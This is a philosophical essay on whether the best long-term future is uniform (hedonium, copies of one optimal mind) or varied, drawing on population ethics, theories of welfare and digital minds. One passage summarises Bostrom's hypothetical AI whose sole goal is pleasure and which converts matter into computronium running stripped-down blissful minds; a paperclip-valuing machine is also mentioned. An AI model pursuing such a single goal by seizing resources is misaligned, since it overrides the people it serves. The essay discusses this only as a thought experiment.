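# Hedonium or Variety: What the Best Long-Term Future Would Contain

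## The two pictures of the best future

Philosophers disagree about what the best possible long-term future would contain. One picture is of a *uniform future*, in which nearly all resources go to copies of whichever single state yields the most value per unit of resource. The other is of a *varied future*, in which the same resources support many kinds of good lives, experiences or other goods. The usual candidate for the single state is *hedonium*, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resource. Some utilitarians accept that a universe full of hedonium would be the best possible outcome, but many other people think it would leave out most of what makes a future worth having.

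In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the choice with two worlds that have the same vast number of inhabitants. In Variety, everyone leads a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. The inhabitants differ in physical form, personality, interests, talents and accomplishments, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, every inhabitant is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety, with the same mind and life history. Homogeneity has more total welfare, a higher average and less inequality. Two principles found in almost all prominent views of population ethics together imply that Homogeneity is better, but MacAskill judges Variety better.

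Nobody has yet had to choose between uniformity and variety with all else equal. Institutions that have tried to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off at the same time, so history is little help in judging uniformity on its own. Digital minds would make such a choice possible. Forethought points out that if minds can run on computers, a future civilisation could search for unusually efficient designs, copy a mind perfectly, and run enormous numbers of the copies.

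### Hedonium, utilitronium and orgasmium

The vocabulary of the debate comes largely from blogs and discussion sites, and writers have not used it consistently. *Utilitronium* had an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, by June 2010. The entry's creator noted that the word appeared in some comments on the site but was hard to find with a search engine. The word is modelled on *computronium*, matter organised to do as much computing as possible. *Utilitronium*, the entry on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, defines it as "relatively homogeneous matter optimized for maximum utility". What counts as utilitronium depends on whose utility is being maximised. For a machine that values only paperclips, it is paperclips. An early draft of the Alignment Forum entry added that for a classical utilitarian it would most likely be computronium running simulated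 minds in the highest pleasure a mind can experience.

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) uses "utilitronium" more narrowly, to mean fairly homogeneous matter and energy optimised for raw bliss. The "shockwave" is the process of converting other matter and energy into this state. Pearce argues that classical utilitarians seem to have a duty to start it by launching self-replicating probes, which would spread utilitronium at close to the speed of light through the galaxy and then the surrounding galaxy clusters.

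LessWrong's entry on hedonium was formerly titled *Orgasmium*. By January 2011, LessWrong users were discussing whether it should have a separate entry from utilitronium. One argued that it should, because utilitronium need not be sentient (paperclips, for example, are not), whereas orgasmium is matter that itself has experiences.

*Hedonium* seems to be the youngest of these words. The entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the word to a 2012 blog post in which Carl Shulman asked whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. Shulman imagined hardware optimised to yield the most pleasure per unit of energy, and a counterpart, *dolorium*, optimised to yield the most pain. His default expectation was that hedonium would yield as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium would yield units of pain.

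Knutsson (2017), in a critical reading of that post, makes two points about the definition. First, hedonium maximises the amount of pleasure, which need not mean the most intense pleasure. A very large number of mild pleasures might add up to more per joule than a small number of ecstatic ones, and nobody knows which would produce more. Second, "the most pleasure per joule" has a definite meaning only if pleasure comes in units that can be added up, and Knutsson doubts that anybody has shown this. Without an account of the units, it is unclear what it would mean to ask whether a joule produces more units of fear or of pride. One proposal in the literature takes the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice as the unit, but hardware built to produce as many such differences as possible might not strike us as especially happy. The doubt about units does not show that hedonium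 is impossible, but anyone who calls hedonium the best use of resources needs to answer it.

The best-known description of how hedonium might come about is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence* considers an AI whose only final goal is pleasure. The AI might first turn matter into computronium, then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To free resources for more pleasure, it would drop every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. That could mean simulating only the brain's reward circuitry, without memory, sensory perception, executive function or language. To save further resources, it might simulate minds coarsely, ignoring the lower-level workings of neurons, or replace frequently repeated computations with a table of stored answers. It might even let many minds share most of their underlying machinery.

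The AI may take a shortcut only if it doesn't spoil the pleasure, as the AI defines pleasure. How simple hedonium would be therefore depends on what pleasure requires, which is an open question. If pleasure turned out to need a memory or a sense of self, the efficient design would have to include it. LessWrong currently defines hedonium as "a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in constant bliss, which assumes an answer. Defining it by output per unit of resource leaves the question open, which is a reason to prefer that definition.

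### Value, welfare and adding up

Mark Schroeder's *Value Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes axiology as concerned with which things are good and how good they are. A full axiology ranks outcomes from better to worse without specifying what anyone ought to do. Classical consequentialists add that one ought always to do whatever would make things go best. Someone who rejects this addition could agree that a universe of hedonium would be the best outcome and still think it wrong to bring it about, say because people already alive would have to die for it.

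*Welfare*, or well-being, is what is good *for* someone, which is narrower than value in general. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

According to hedonism, a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. In one thought experiment, a soul waiting to be born may choose between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels a faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life is the better choice if it is long enough. Many people say they would never choose it,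 while some hedonists accept that they should if it lasts long enough. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by also ranking pleasures by quality, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. A follower of Mill who had to choose one experience to fill the universe would presumably not choose one that reward circuitry could produce alone.

Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Robert Nozick's *experience machine* has drawn many people towards this view. The machine would give its user any experience, such as that of writing a great novel, and the user would never know it was unreal. Somebody who wants to write a great novel does not get that wish inside the machine, however good it feels. But desire theories also have odd implications. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all the alternatives,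 wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. On some desire theories, counting grass is the best life for her. A planner who could design minds from scratch could easily mass-produce minds with desires as easy to satisfy as hers. "Utilitronium" can describe this product too, since the EA Forum editors note that the word may be understood broadly, for whichever state is regarded as the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences for a preference utilitarian.

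Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better even apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Theories with more than one item on the list are *pluralist*. Most pluralists agree with hedonists that pleasure is good for people and disagree only about whether anything else is (Pummer 2017). A pluralist can therefore accept that hedonium has value but hold that it supplies only one of several goods.

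A theory of welfare tells us what to count. It takes a further principle to get from the welfare of individuals to the value of a whole world. According to the *total view*, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of welfare:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is the welfare of one being, with a minus sign for those whose existence is bad for them. The formula has no term for what the beings are like. A thousand different lives at welfare level 10 and a thousand copies of one life at level 10 both come to 10,000, so the total view ranks them as equally good. Hedonism combined with the total view gives the axiology of classical utilitarianism, but the two parts are independent. One can give up hedonism and go on adding.

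The last distinction is between *intrinsic* and *instrumental* value. Money is good because of what it leads to, and according to the traditional argument, this chain must end in something good for its own sake. Almost everyone grants that variety has instrumental value, since different ways of living produce discoveries and people learn from them. The dispute is over whether variety also has intrinsic value. The word "intrinsic" can mislead here. Schroeder notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many philosophers think a thing can be good for its own sake because of how it relates to other things. Variety would have to be good in something like this way, since an experience is varied or repetitive only in comparison with others.

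### Variety of what?

People who say that a good future must be varied may mean variety within a life, across lives, or in the kinds of goods that exist. A future can have some of these without the others. If one rich life, with a childhood, two or three careers, a long marriage, a good deal of music and some grief, were copied a trillion times, each inhabitant would have a varied life, but there would be no variety across lives. A world of a trillion minds, each having a single unchanging sensation different from all the others, would have enormous variety across lives but none within them. Variety in kinds of goods is separate from both. A world might contain every possible pleasure and nothing else, which an objective list theorist would consider a wide range of a single good, while the trillion copies of the rich life might contain knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure.

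So a reason for wanting one sort of variety is not necessarily a reason for wanting the others. Most of us would not choose to relive one perfect hour forever. Someone could share that preference and still not care whether people they will never meet are living lives just like theirs.

A world's variety also depends on the unit one counts. Forethought uses *value-bearer* for anything that can have a level of welfare, which may be a whole life, a single experience or one satisfied preference. The *type* of a value-bearer is its qualitative character apart from that level. For an experience, this might include whether it is joyful or awed, whether it is visual or tactile, how complex it is and what it represents. The trillion copies of the rich life contain only one type if lives are the units, but a great many if experiences are, because that life includes many different experiences.

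### Uniform and simple

A uniform future contains a great deal of repetition, while a simple future has parts with little internal structure. The two are easy to confuse because the standard image of hedonium has both features, but neither implies the other. MacAskill's Homogeneity is perfectly uniform, but each inhabitant has a personality, interests and a full life history. The repeated unit could even be a whole civilisation with thousands of years of art and science. The trillion unchanging sensations, each different from the others, are simple but not uniform.

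The Alignment Forum entry says that for complex values "no homogeneous organization of matter will have optimal utility". That is plausible if "homogeneous" means without internal structure, like a block of metal, but it does not follow if the word only means repetitive. Complex values might call for as many copies as possible of one very complicated unit. To rule that out, the values must include something that further copies fail to supply.

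The distinction also affects how much we can infer from people's dislike of hedonium. Pearce thinks that utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold" partly because people expect to lose themselves in undifferentiated bliss. He contrasts it with a future of "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which minds keep their memories and most of their preferences but feel far better than anyone does now. The two futures differ in several ways, including how simple the minds are, whether anyone's self survives and how alike the minds are. Preferring the second therefore does not show that someone objects to repetition itself. MacAskill's pair of worlds is a better test, because the individuals in both are complex and have excellent lives.

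### The main positions

| Position | What is good in itself | How value combines | What the best future contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonists who accept hedonium | Pleasure | Add up pleasure and subtract pain | Hedonium, in whatever form proves most efficient |
| Pluralists who add value up | Several goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship | Add up the goods | Copies of the most efficient combination of goods |
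| Those who value variety in itself | Good lives or experiences, and the range of them | Near-duplicates add less, or the range adds value of its own | Many different kinds of good lives or experiences |
| Those who value variety only as a means | Pleasure or a list of goods | Usually by addition | Variety for as long as it raises the total |

The Saturation View, the 2026 axiology that MacAskill's note introduces, belongs in the third row. The last row overlaps with the top two, since a hedonist or an additive pluralist can also want a great deal of variety for a very long time. As long as nobody knows which state is most efficient, trying many different ones is a sensible way to find out. Their practical disagreement with someone who values variety in itself would begin only when the search was over and the most efficient design was ready to copy.

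## Why adding up value leads to a uniform future

Suppose a planner has 100 units of resource, which could be energy, matter or computing time, and can spend them on three types of life. Each unit yields 10 units of welfare if it goes to type A, 9 if it goes to type B and 7.5 if it goes to type C. The planner accepts the total view, so the value of a plan is

V = 10a + 9b + 7.5c, where a + b + c = 100

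and a, b and c are the amounts spent on each type. Spending everything on A gives 1,000. Splitting the budget equally gives about 883. No split can beat 1,000, because moving one unit from B to A always gains 1, and moving one unit from C to A always gains 2.5. These gains stay the same however many A lives there already are, so the planner has no reason to stop before the last unit.

O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, applies the same kind of calculation to species. A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. Even if a human gets 100 times as much pleasure from eating as a mouse does, the food produces six times as much pleasure when mice eat it. O'Brien concludes that on simple hedonism, someone who wants to maximise total welfare has reason to move towards a world of happy mice, or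 of whichever species turns out to be most efficient. If philosophy, excellent music and the like instead contribute vastly more to welfare than simple pleasures do, humans might be the most efficient species, and maximising welfare would then mean paving over wilderness to make room for more of them. Which species is most efficient depends on the theory of welfare, but both theories favour filling as much of the planet as possible with a single species.

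These two worlds are uniform only in species, since individual mice differ from one another and so do individual people. But a planner who could choose among individual designs would apply the same test to them and end up with copies of one design.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that several types might tie for first place. The total view would then be indifferent between copying one of them and mixing them. An exact tie would also be quite a coincidence, given how many things a future civilisation could do with its resources. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-best future would be to reach, argues that the gaps in value are likely to be large, with a few uses of resources probably yielding far more than almost all the others. Part of the evidence is a preliminary survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice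 as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds nobody has built, and a more intense experience might also take more resources to produce. The essay leaves open what the most valuable use would be. It could be a planet with a history lasting whole epochs, or a brief and simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

The derivation also assumes constant returns, meaning that the millionth A life takes no more resources than the first. If A lives needed some rare element, the planner would make them until the next one yielded less than 9 per unit, and then turn to B. So scarcity could produce a mixture even on the total view. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives a reason to expect scarcity to matter less as a civilisation grows. The universe is much the same everywhere at large scales, so the most welfare a civilisation can produce should be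 roughly proportional to the resources it controls.

### Diminishing returns within a type

Now change one assumption. Keep the same yields, but let the value of each type be the square root of the welfare it contains:

V = √(10a) + √(9b) + √(7.5c)

Spending everything on A now scores only 31.6. Taking one unit away from A lowers the score by 0.16, and spending that unit on C raises it by 2.74, even though C is the least efficient type. The planner should keep moving resources until one more unit would raise the score equally whichever type received it. With square roots, that means spending on each type in proportion to its yield, with about 38 per cent on A, 34 on B and 28 on C. This plan scores 51.5. It produces about 895 units of welfare instead of 1,000, so the planner gives up roughly a tenth of the welfare. An equal split scores 51.4, so the exact proportions hardly matter as long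 as every type gets a good share.

The square root is only an example. Any curve works if it flattens enough that another unit devoted to A eventually adds less value than the first unit devoted to B. The Saturation View uses a curve that flattens towards an upper limit.

The result depends, though, on whether the curve is applied to each type separately or to the world as a whole. If we take the square root of the world's total welfare, the plan with only A scores 31.6 and the equal split 29.7. A wins again, because taking the square root of every total leaves their order unchanged. So believing that the value of a whole world has an upper limit doesn't by itself give someone a reason to want variety. An upper limit does make waste matter less, since, as *No Easy Eutopia* points out, a civilisation can then make up for using resources inefficiently by using more of them.

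Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, so they apply diminishing returns to each individual's welfare. This can change which life is best to copy, but the planner still copies only one. In the example, the planner diversifies because returns diminish within each type separately.

### The proof from Pareto and Anonymity

MacAskill's argument about Variety and Homogeneity needs no budget, and it doesn't require adding anything up. Recall that the two worlds have equally many inhabitants, and that everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. The argument relies on two principles:

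- **Pareto:** If two worlds contain the same beings, and everyone is at least as well off in one of them and someone is better off, then that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** If two worlds contain the same number of beings at each welfare level, they are equally good.

An example with three people shows how the proof works. Suppose Variety contains a painter at welfare 98, a mathematician at 99 and a diver at 100. Homogeneity contains three copies of the diver, each at 100.

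1. Imagine a middle world, Variety*, with the same painter, mathematician and diver, but with all three at 100. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
2. Variety* and Homogeneity each contain three beings at welfare 100. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The proof requires only that Variety* be possible, not that it be likely or achievable with the resources available. It also works however small the differences in welfare are, for example if the painter and the mathematician started at 99.999. If all three people in Variety were already at 100, Anonymity alone would make the two worlds equally good. So these principles imply that variety has no value, though not that it is bad. It follows that the slightest gain in welfare for one person outweighs any amount of variety.

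Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up a principle, and Anonymity looks like the easier one to abandon. Much of its appeal comes from impartiality, the thought that it shouldn't matter *who* is at which level. But Anonymity also makes the character of the lives irrelevant. Forethought proposes a weaker principle, on which two worlds are equally good if they match in both welfare levels and types. This still rules out favouring the painter over the diver for being who they are, and it doesn't imply that Variety* and Homogeneity are equally good.

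Defending variety requires weakening Pareto as well as Anonymity. Suppose the painter and the mathematician could have led lives exactly like the diver's, at welfare 100. That world contains the same three people as Variety, with two of them better off and nobody worse off. Pareto alone implies that it is better, even though it has no variety. MacAskill therefore restricts Pareto to comparisons in which the types stay the same, whereas Elliott Thornley treats the conflict with Pareto as an objection to valuing variety at all.

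### Average, critical-level and egalitarian views

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, represent a population simply by the number of beings at each welfare level. Under this description, Variety* and Homogeneity are the same population. Many of the best-known axiologies need no further information, which is why they rank MacAskill's worlds alike. Here are four of them, applied to the world of three people:

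| View | Value of a world | Variety | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of welfare | 297 | 300 |
| Average | The sum of welfare divided by the number of beings | 99 | 100 |
| Critical-level, with the level at 50 | The sum of welfare after subtracting 50 for each being | 147 | 150 |
| Prioritarian, using square roots | The sum of the square roots of welfare | 29.85 | 30 |

Egalitarians, who think that inequality makes an outcome worse, have a further reason to favour Homogeneity, because everyone there is equally well off. Variable value theories don't favour Variety either. On the simple version in *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey of the field, each additional person adds less value as the population grows. This reduction is the same whatever the person is like, so a copy's value is reduced no more than an original's. Since the two worlds have the same number of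 people, the one with the higher average welfare is better on this view.

The views do disagree about what to copy. Suppose a small life uses 1 unit of resources and has welfare 10, while a large life uses 10 units and has welfare 80. With 100 units, a planner can create either a hundred small lives, with total welfare of 1,000, or ten large ones, with 800. On the total view, the small lives are better. On a critical-level view with the level at 5, the small lives are worth 500 and the large ones 750, so the planner should copy the large life.

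On the average view the large life is also best, but one such life is as good as ten. *Population Ethics* lists this among the view's problems, since it implies that a single extremely happy individual would be better than ten billion people who are very slightly less happy. Taken on its own, the average view might therefore recommend a future with one inhabitant rather than a vast number of copies, which would hardly be more varied.

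The average view gives a different answer once we count beings who exist whatever the planner does. Suppose a billion such beings live elsewhere, at an average welfare of 5. Adding the hundred small lives raises the average by about 500 billionths of a unit, and adding the ten large lives raises it by about 750 billionths. These are the critical-level scores divided by a billion. A planner who wants to raise the average should now make as many copies of the large life as the budget allows. Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result: with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level view, and various egalitarian theories converge to prioritarianism. How large that population must be depends on the options, so whether the result applies to a civilisation that spreads across many galaxies depends on how much life exists elsewhere.

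Some *person-affecting* views are an exception. On the standard version, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and many who hold this also deny that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. If they are right, and Variety and Homogeneity have no inhabitants in common, then neither future is better for anyone, so we can't conclude that Homogeneity is better or that Variety is.

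### Pluralists who add

It is tempting to think that only hedonists have this problem, and that anyone who values several different things will want a future with many different things in it. That doesn't follow. Take a pluralist who values pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and who adds them up. Suppose the options yield these amounts per unit of resource:

| Type of life | Pleasure | Knowledge | Friendship | Sum |
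|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure-seekers | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Scholars | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Companions | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Once the pluralist adds up each row, every type has a single total, and the original derivation applies, so all the resources should go to companions. Each companion has some of all three goods, but there is only one kind of companion, and adding more goods to the list would not change this.

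Pluralism doesn't even guarantee that the copied life will be a rich one. Suppose a stripped-down mind yields 12 units of pleasure per unit of resource and nothing else. It produces more value per unit of resource than the companions do, so the pluralist should fill the universe with hedonium despite believing that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. To avoid this result while still adding up value, the pluralist would have to argue that pleasure never takes so few resources to produce compared with the other goods, or that it counts for less.

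Another option is to multiply goods instead of adding them. Forethought suggests in *Better Futures* that the value of the future might be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one would ruin the whole. A future of happy and free clones could then fall far short of the ideal, but that is because diversity is itself one of the factors. Suppose the planner multiplied only the world's totals of pleasure, knowledge and friendship. A future without friendship would be worth nothing, yet the best way to score well might still be to build three separate monocultures, each producing one good, with almost no variety across lives.

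### When welfare depends on other people

The argument so far assumes that a copy's life is as good for the copy as the original life was for the original person. One reader of Forethought's newsletter denied that this would be true in Homogeneity. Suppose the best-off person in Variety has a husband, two close friends and a rival. In Homogeneity everyone is a copy of her, so none of these people exist. If each copy seems to be living the original's life, all her relationships are fake, much as they would be in Nozick's experience machine. On a desire theory or an objective list theory, this could leave her much worse off than the original. If the copies know the truth, they spend their lives among duplicates of themselves, and the reader saw no reason to expect them to be happier than the average person in Variety.

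Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's post about the two worlds, points out that the thought experiment fixes the welfare levels in advance, so they already reflect any harm from a lack of variety. This is a good defence of the proof, which applies to any pair of worlds with those levels, but it leaves open whether a world of copies could reach them. A hedonist can say it could, since an imaginary husband might give as much pleasure as a real one. For someone who thinks a good life requires real relationships with people unlike oneself, a world of copies with that much welfare may be impossible.

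The planner then has to copy something larger than a person. Another reader, replying to MacAskill's follow-up post on his own blog, suggested communities. Say that a mind living among its own duplicates uses 1 unit of resources and has welfare 8, while a member of a community of 100 different people uses 1.1 units and has welfare 12. One community yields 1,200 units of welfare from 110 units of resources, or about 10.9 per unit, compared with 8 for the duplicates. With 110,000 units of resources, the planner should build 1,000 identical communities. The result would contain 100 kinds of people, and would still contain only 100 if the planner had ten times the resources and built 10,000 communities.

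The same reader notes that this reply is compatible with separability, the principle that unaffected beings make no difference to which option is better. Separability concerns how much someone at a given welfare level adds to the value of the world, while the point about relationships concerns what determines that level. Someone who holds the total view can therefore consistently accept the point about relationships, which gives them a reason to want some variety.

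The planner still needs only as much variety as the relationships require. If people also benefit from meeting foreign cultures, the unit might have to be a planet. If they benefit from trade and travel between planets, it might be a cluster of stars. *No Easy Eutopia* gives a general reason to expect the unit to stop growing at some size. On views that are linear in resources, large enough parcels of space and time contribute value independently of one another, so it makes sense to find the best parcel and repeat it. There would be nothing to repeat if everyone's welfare depended on the whole civilisation, as it might if people strongly wanted their world to have no duplicate anywhere. But a planner who can design minds could leave that desire out.

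The reader who proposed communities thought that a universe of copies of an improved Earth was "not obviously worse" than a more pluralistic one. Such copies do seem to answer much of the original worry, because people on an improved Earth have real friends, many kinds of work and a history, so their lives are neither thin nor illusory. The remaining worry is repetition. On the total view, a billion planets where the same composers write the same symphonies and the same couples meet on the same afternoons are better than a billion planets with different histories whose inhabitants are worse off by one part in a million. Anyone who thinks this is wrong objects to repetition itself, but they may well be less confident in that objection than in their rejection of hedonium.

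The strength of the objection depends on how finely we divide lives and worlds into types. A further comment on Forethought's newsletter describes copying a single life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and moral effort. The copies would leave out, for instance, an artist who lives like a monk and makes only one kind of painting. If only broad categories matter, the copied life already covers most of what is worth having. If every difference matters, the artist's absence is a loss, but so is the absence of every trivial variation, and valuing variety starts to look like wanting every permutation for its own sake. An improved Earth would include the artist and much else, so an objection to copying it has to rest on even finer differences. Someone who defends the objection needs a principled middle ground, on which a planet with its own arts and institutions adds something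 that another copy would not, but a planet that differs only in the colour of one front door does not.

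## Efficient minds, and whether exact copies count

The planner in these examples already knew how much welfare each type of life would yield per unit of resource. Nobody has such figures for real minds, and it isn't obvious how to calculate them. "Per unit of resource" might mean per joule of energy, per computation or per kilogram of matter, and the design that does best on one measure may not do best on another. A mind that runs on rare hardware could take a lot of resources to build but few to run. A civilisation that expected to last for billions of years would care mostly about the resources needed to run it.

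How quickly resource needs rise as experiences get better also matters. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers robots that spread through space creating pleasure, where each improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last. Suppose bringing a planet to half its potential takes 1 unit of resources and perfecting it takes 5 more. Six units can then produce either one perfect planet or six half-good ones, which together contain three times as much pleasure. Trammell concludes that the robots should leave many planets mediocre, though less so if time is limited, because spreading further brings diminishing returns. A planner who wants the most pleasure may therefore settle for much less than the best experience available.

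### Super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They describe nine ways in which digital minds might qualify, some of which require no change in what the minds are like. Software is quick to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow until it ran out of hardware. Each mind would also take few resources to maintain, since it would need no food or housing and would never fall ill. They suppose, rather than estimate, that the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. They expect the cost of a year of good life to fall far below the human cost.

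Digital minds could also be fast. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so minds with human-like abilities might think thousands or even millions of times faster than we do. A planner who adds up welfare gains less from this than one might expect, because doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, which could instead run two minds at the original speed. Speed also helps only if a pleasure's value depends on how long it feels. Shulman and Bostrom believe it does, but the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this as an open question. If clock time counted instead, the planner should run minds as slowly as their pleasures allowed, to save hardware.

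Other routes depend on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would consider the human brain a poor source of pleasure. We enjoy food less as we become full, and boredom and tolerance weaken pleasures we repeat. Designers could remove these limits, and perhaps build minds capable of pleasures that no human brain can produce.

If well-being consists in having one's desires satisfied, designers could give minds desires even easier to satisfy than those of the mathematician who counts grass. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are the desires that at least fourteen stars exist and that someone press a particular red button at least once. Some desire theories exclude unreasonable desires, or count only those that the subject endorses. Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could meet these conditions too, for instance by giving minds ordinary desires for love and achievement and satisfying them in virtual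 reality. Making desires superhumanly strong is harder. Standard utility theory defines the strength of a desire only relative to the same agent's other desires, so multiplying all of a mind's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices. We would need some further way to compare minds before we could say that one wants things a thousand times more than another.

On objective list theories, welfare can include goods such as friendship. If friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, digital minds could perhaps sustain more and deeper friendships than people can. So giving up hedonism changes which mind is efficient, but on most theories it would still be possible to design minds that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources.

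The last route is to change the size of minds. Suppose that doubling the resources a mind uses multiplies its welfare by 1.8. Two small minds would then have more welfare than one large mind using the same resources, and the planner should keep going down to the smallest mind that has any welfare. If doubling the resources multiplies welfare by 2.2, the planner should instead build a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship changed near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence. They add that even if our size were ideal, our brain structure probably wouldn't be. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people.

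Giant minds would make the future less repetitive than in the usual picture of hedonium. If the best use of a star system were a single mind of that size, no system would contain two copies of the same mind, though the planner would still have reason to build the same mind around every star.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) assumes by default that the pleasure hedonium yields per joule (H) equals the pain dolorium yields per joule (D). An obvious objection is that the worst pains seem far more intense than the best pleasures.

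Shulman and Bostrom explain this difference by evolution. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have favoured pains that motivate more intensely than any pleasure. If so, the difference comes from the dangers our ancestors faced, and designed minds need not share it. This answers the objection but gives no positive reason to think that the two rates are equal.

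Shulman's positive reasons, as Knutsson quotes them, include data on how agents choose between pains and pleasures and on how many neurons, or their equivalents, are involved. Knutsson asks how we could use data about existing humans and animals to predict what optimised hardware would do. Counting neurons doesn't help either until we know which amount of pleasure to compare with which amount of pain. The two rates also leave out the cost of developing the hardware, and it might be easier to work out how to build a machine that suffers than one that feels joy.

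Some theories of pleasure reject the comparison between the best and worst possible experiences. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If nothing is better than perfect contentment, there is no reason to assume that the best possible experience is as good as the worst is bad.

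A planner choosing among happy futures needs to know only H, but D matters too if a future might contain suffering. Suppose a civilisation turns 99 per cent of its resources into hedonium and the other 1 per cent becomes dolorium. If H = D, the result is 98 per cent as good as turning everything into hedonium. If D is a hundred times H, the pain slightly outweighs the pleasure.

### How simple a blissful mind could be

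If small minds are more efficient, the limit might be something like the reward circuitry described in *Superintelligence*, which runs without memory, perception or language. Whether such circuitry would feel any pleasure depends partly on what pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) notes that pleasures may be very diverse experiences that have in common only that they are good or attractive. If pleasure is instead one simple feeling, a circuit might be able to produce it on its own. If a sensation is pleasant because its subject wants to be feeling it, pleasure requires a subject with desires about its own sensations, and a bare reward signal doesn't provide that.

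Functionalism also makes the stripped-down version doubtful. Heyman (2021) explains in *Information Utilitarianism* that functionalists define a mental state by how it interacts with sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. A fuel gauge taken out of a car can still have its needle at "full", but it no longer measures anything. Similarly, if we remove everything reward circuitry normally interacts with, a functionalist may deny that its activity is still pleasure. How much we could remove before it stopped being pleasure would depend on the details of the functionalist theory.

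Consciousness may also require integration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* describes a driver who feels the warm steering wheel, hears a song on the radio and thinks that it's a good day. These experiences seem to be parts of a whole, and she can think about them together and recognise them all as hers. If all consciousness had to be like this, a blissful mind would need several experiences to combine and some sense of itself. But this may be true only of minds as rich as ours, since a mind with a single sensation would have nothing to integrate.

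Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, denies that integration is necessary, and gives the example of the fifth bite of a breakfast you ate 38 days ago. You have forgotten it and it has almost no connection with your present experience, but it was fully yours at the time. This is a good reason to think that an experience can occur without leaving a lasting memory, but it doesn't show that a mind unable to retain anything from one moment to the next could have enjoyed the breakfast.

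Current theories of consciousness don't reliably establish how simple a conscious system can be. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many of the theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. One could conclude that a unit of hedonium might be tiny, or that these theories are incomplete.

A hedonist who dislikes the idea of bare circuitry may hope that pleasure requires a rich mental life. Anyone who would reject the circuitry even if pleasure didn't require this must think that something besides pleasure matters, so the science of pleasure can't settle what they should want the future to contain.

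### Gradients of bliss

Instead of uniform bliss, David Pearce proposes a civilisation whose members experience gradients of bliss and keep their other mental capacities. They would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their low points could be better than the best experiences humans have now. These differences would guide them as pain and disappointment guide us. A mind that felt equally good whatever happened would get no guidance from its feelings, and Pearce argues that intelligence requires sensitivity to good and bad stimuli. He also points out that orgasmic bliss isn't about anything. Minds whose pleasures respond to the world could look after themselves and their surroundings, and so survive indefinitely.

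It is uncertain whether minds could run entirely on gradients of bliss. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses several speculative explanations for why animals have both, but does not settle whether artificial minds could do without suffering.

Pearce's argument explains why uniformly blissful minds couldn't run their own civilisation, but it doesn't show that uniform bliss is less valuable. Machines without feelings might do the maintenance, and the planner would then compare the two kinds of mind by how much pleasure they produced for the energy they used. If a mind with gradients averaged 95 units of pleasure and used five times as much energy as a simple one that stayed at 100, the simple one would produce over five times as much pleasure per unit of energy. Pearce's advice that classical utilitarians must work towards gradients applies only to the foreseeable future.

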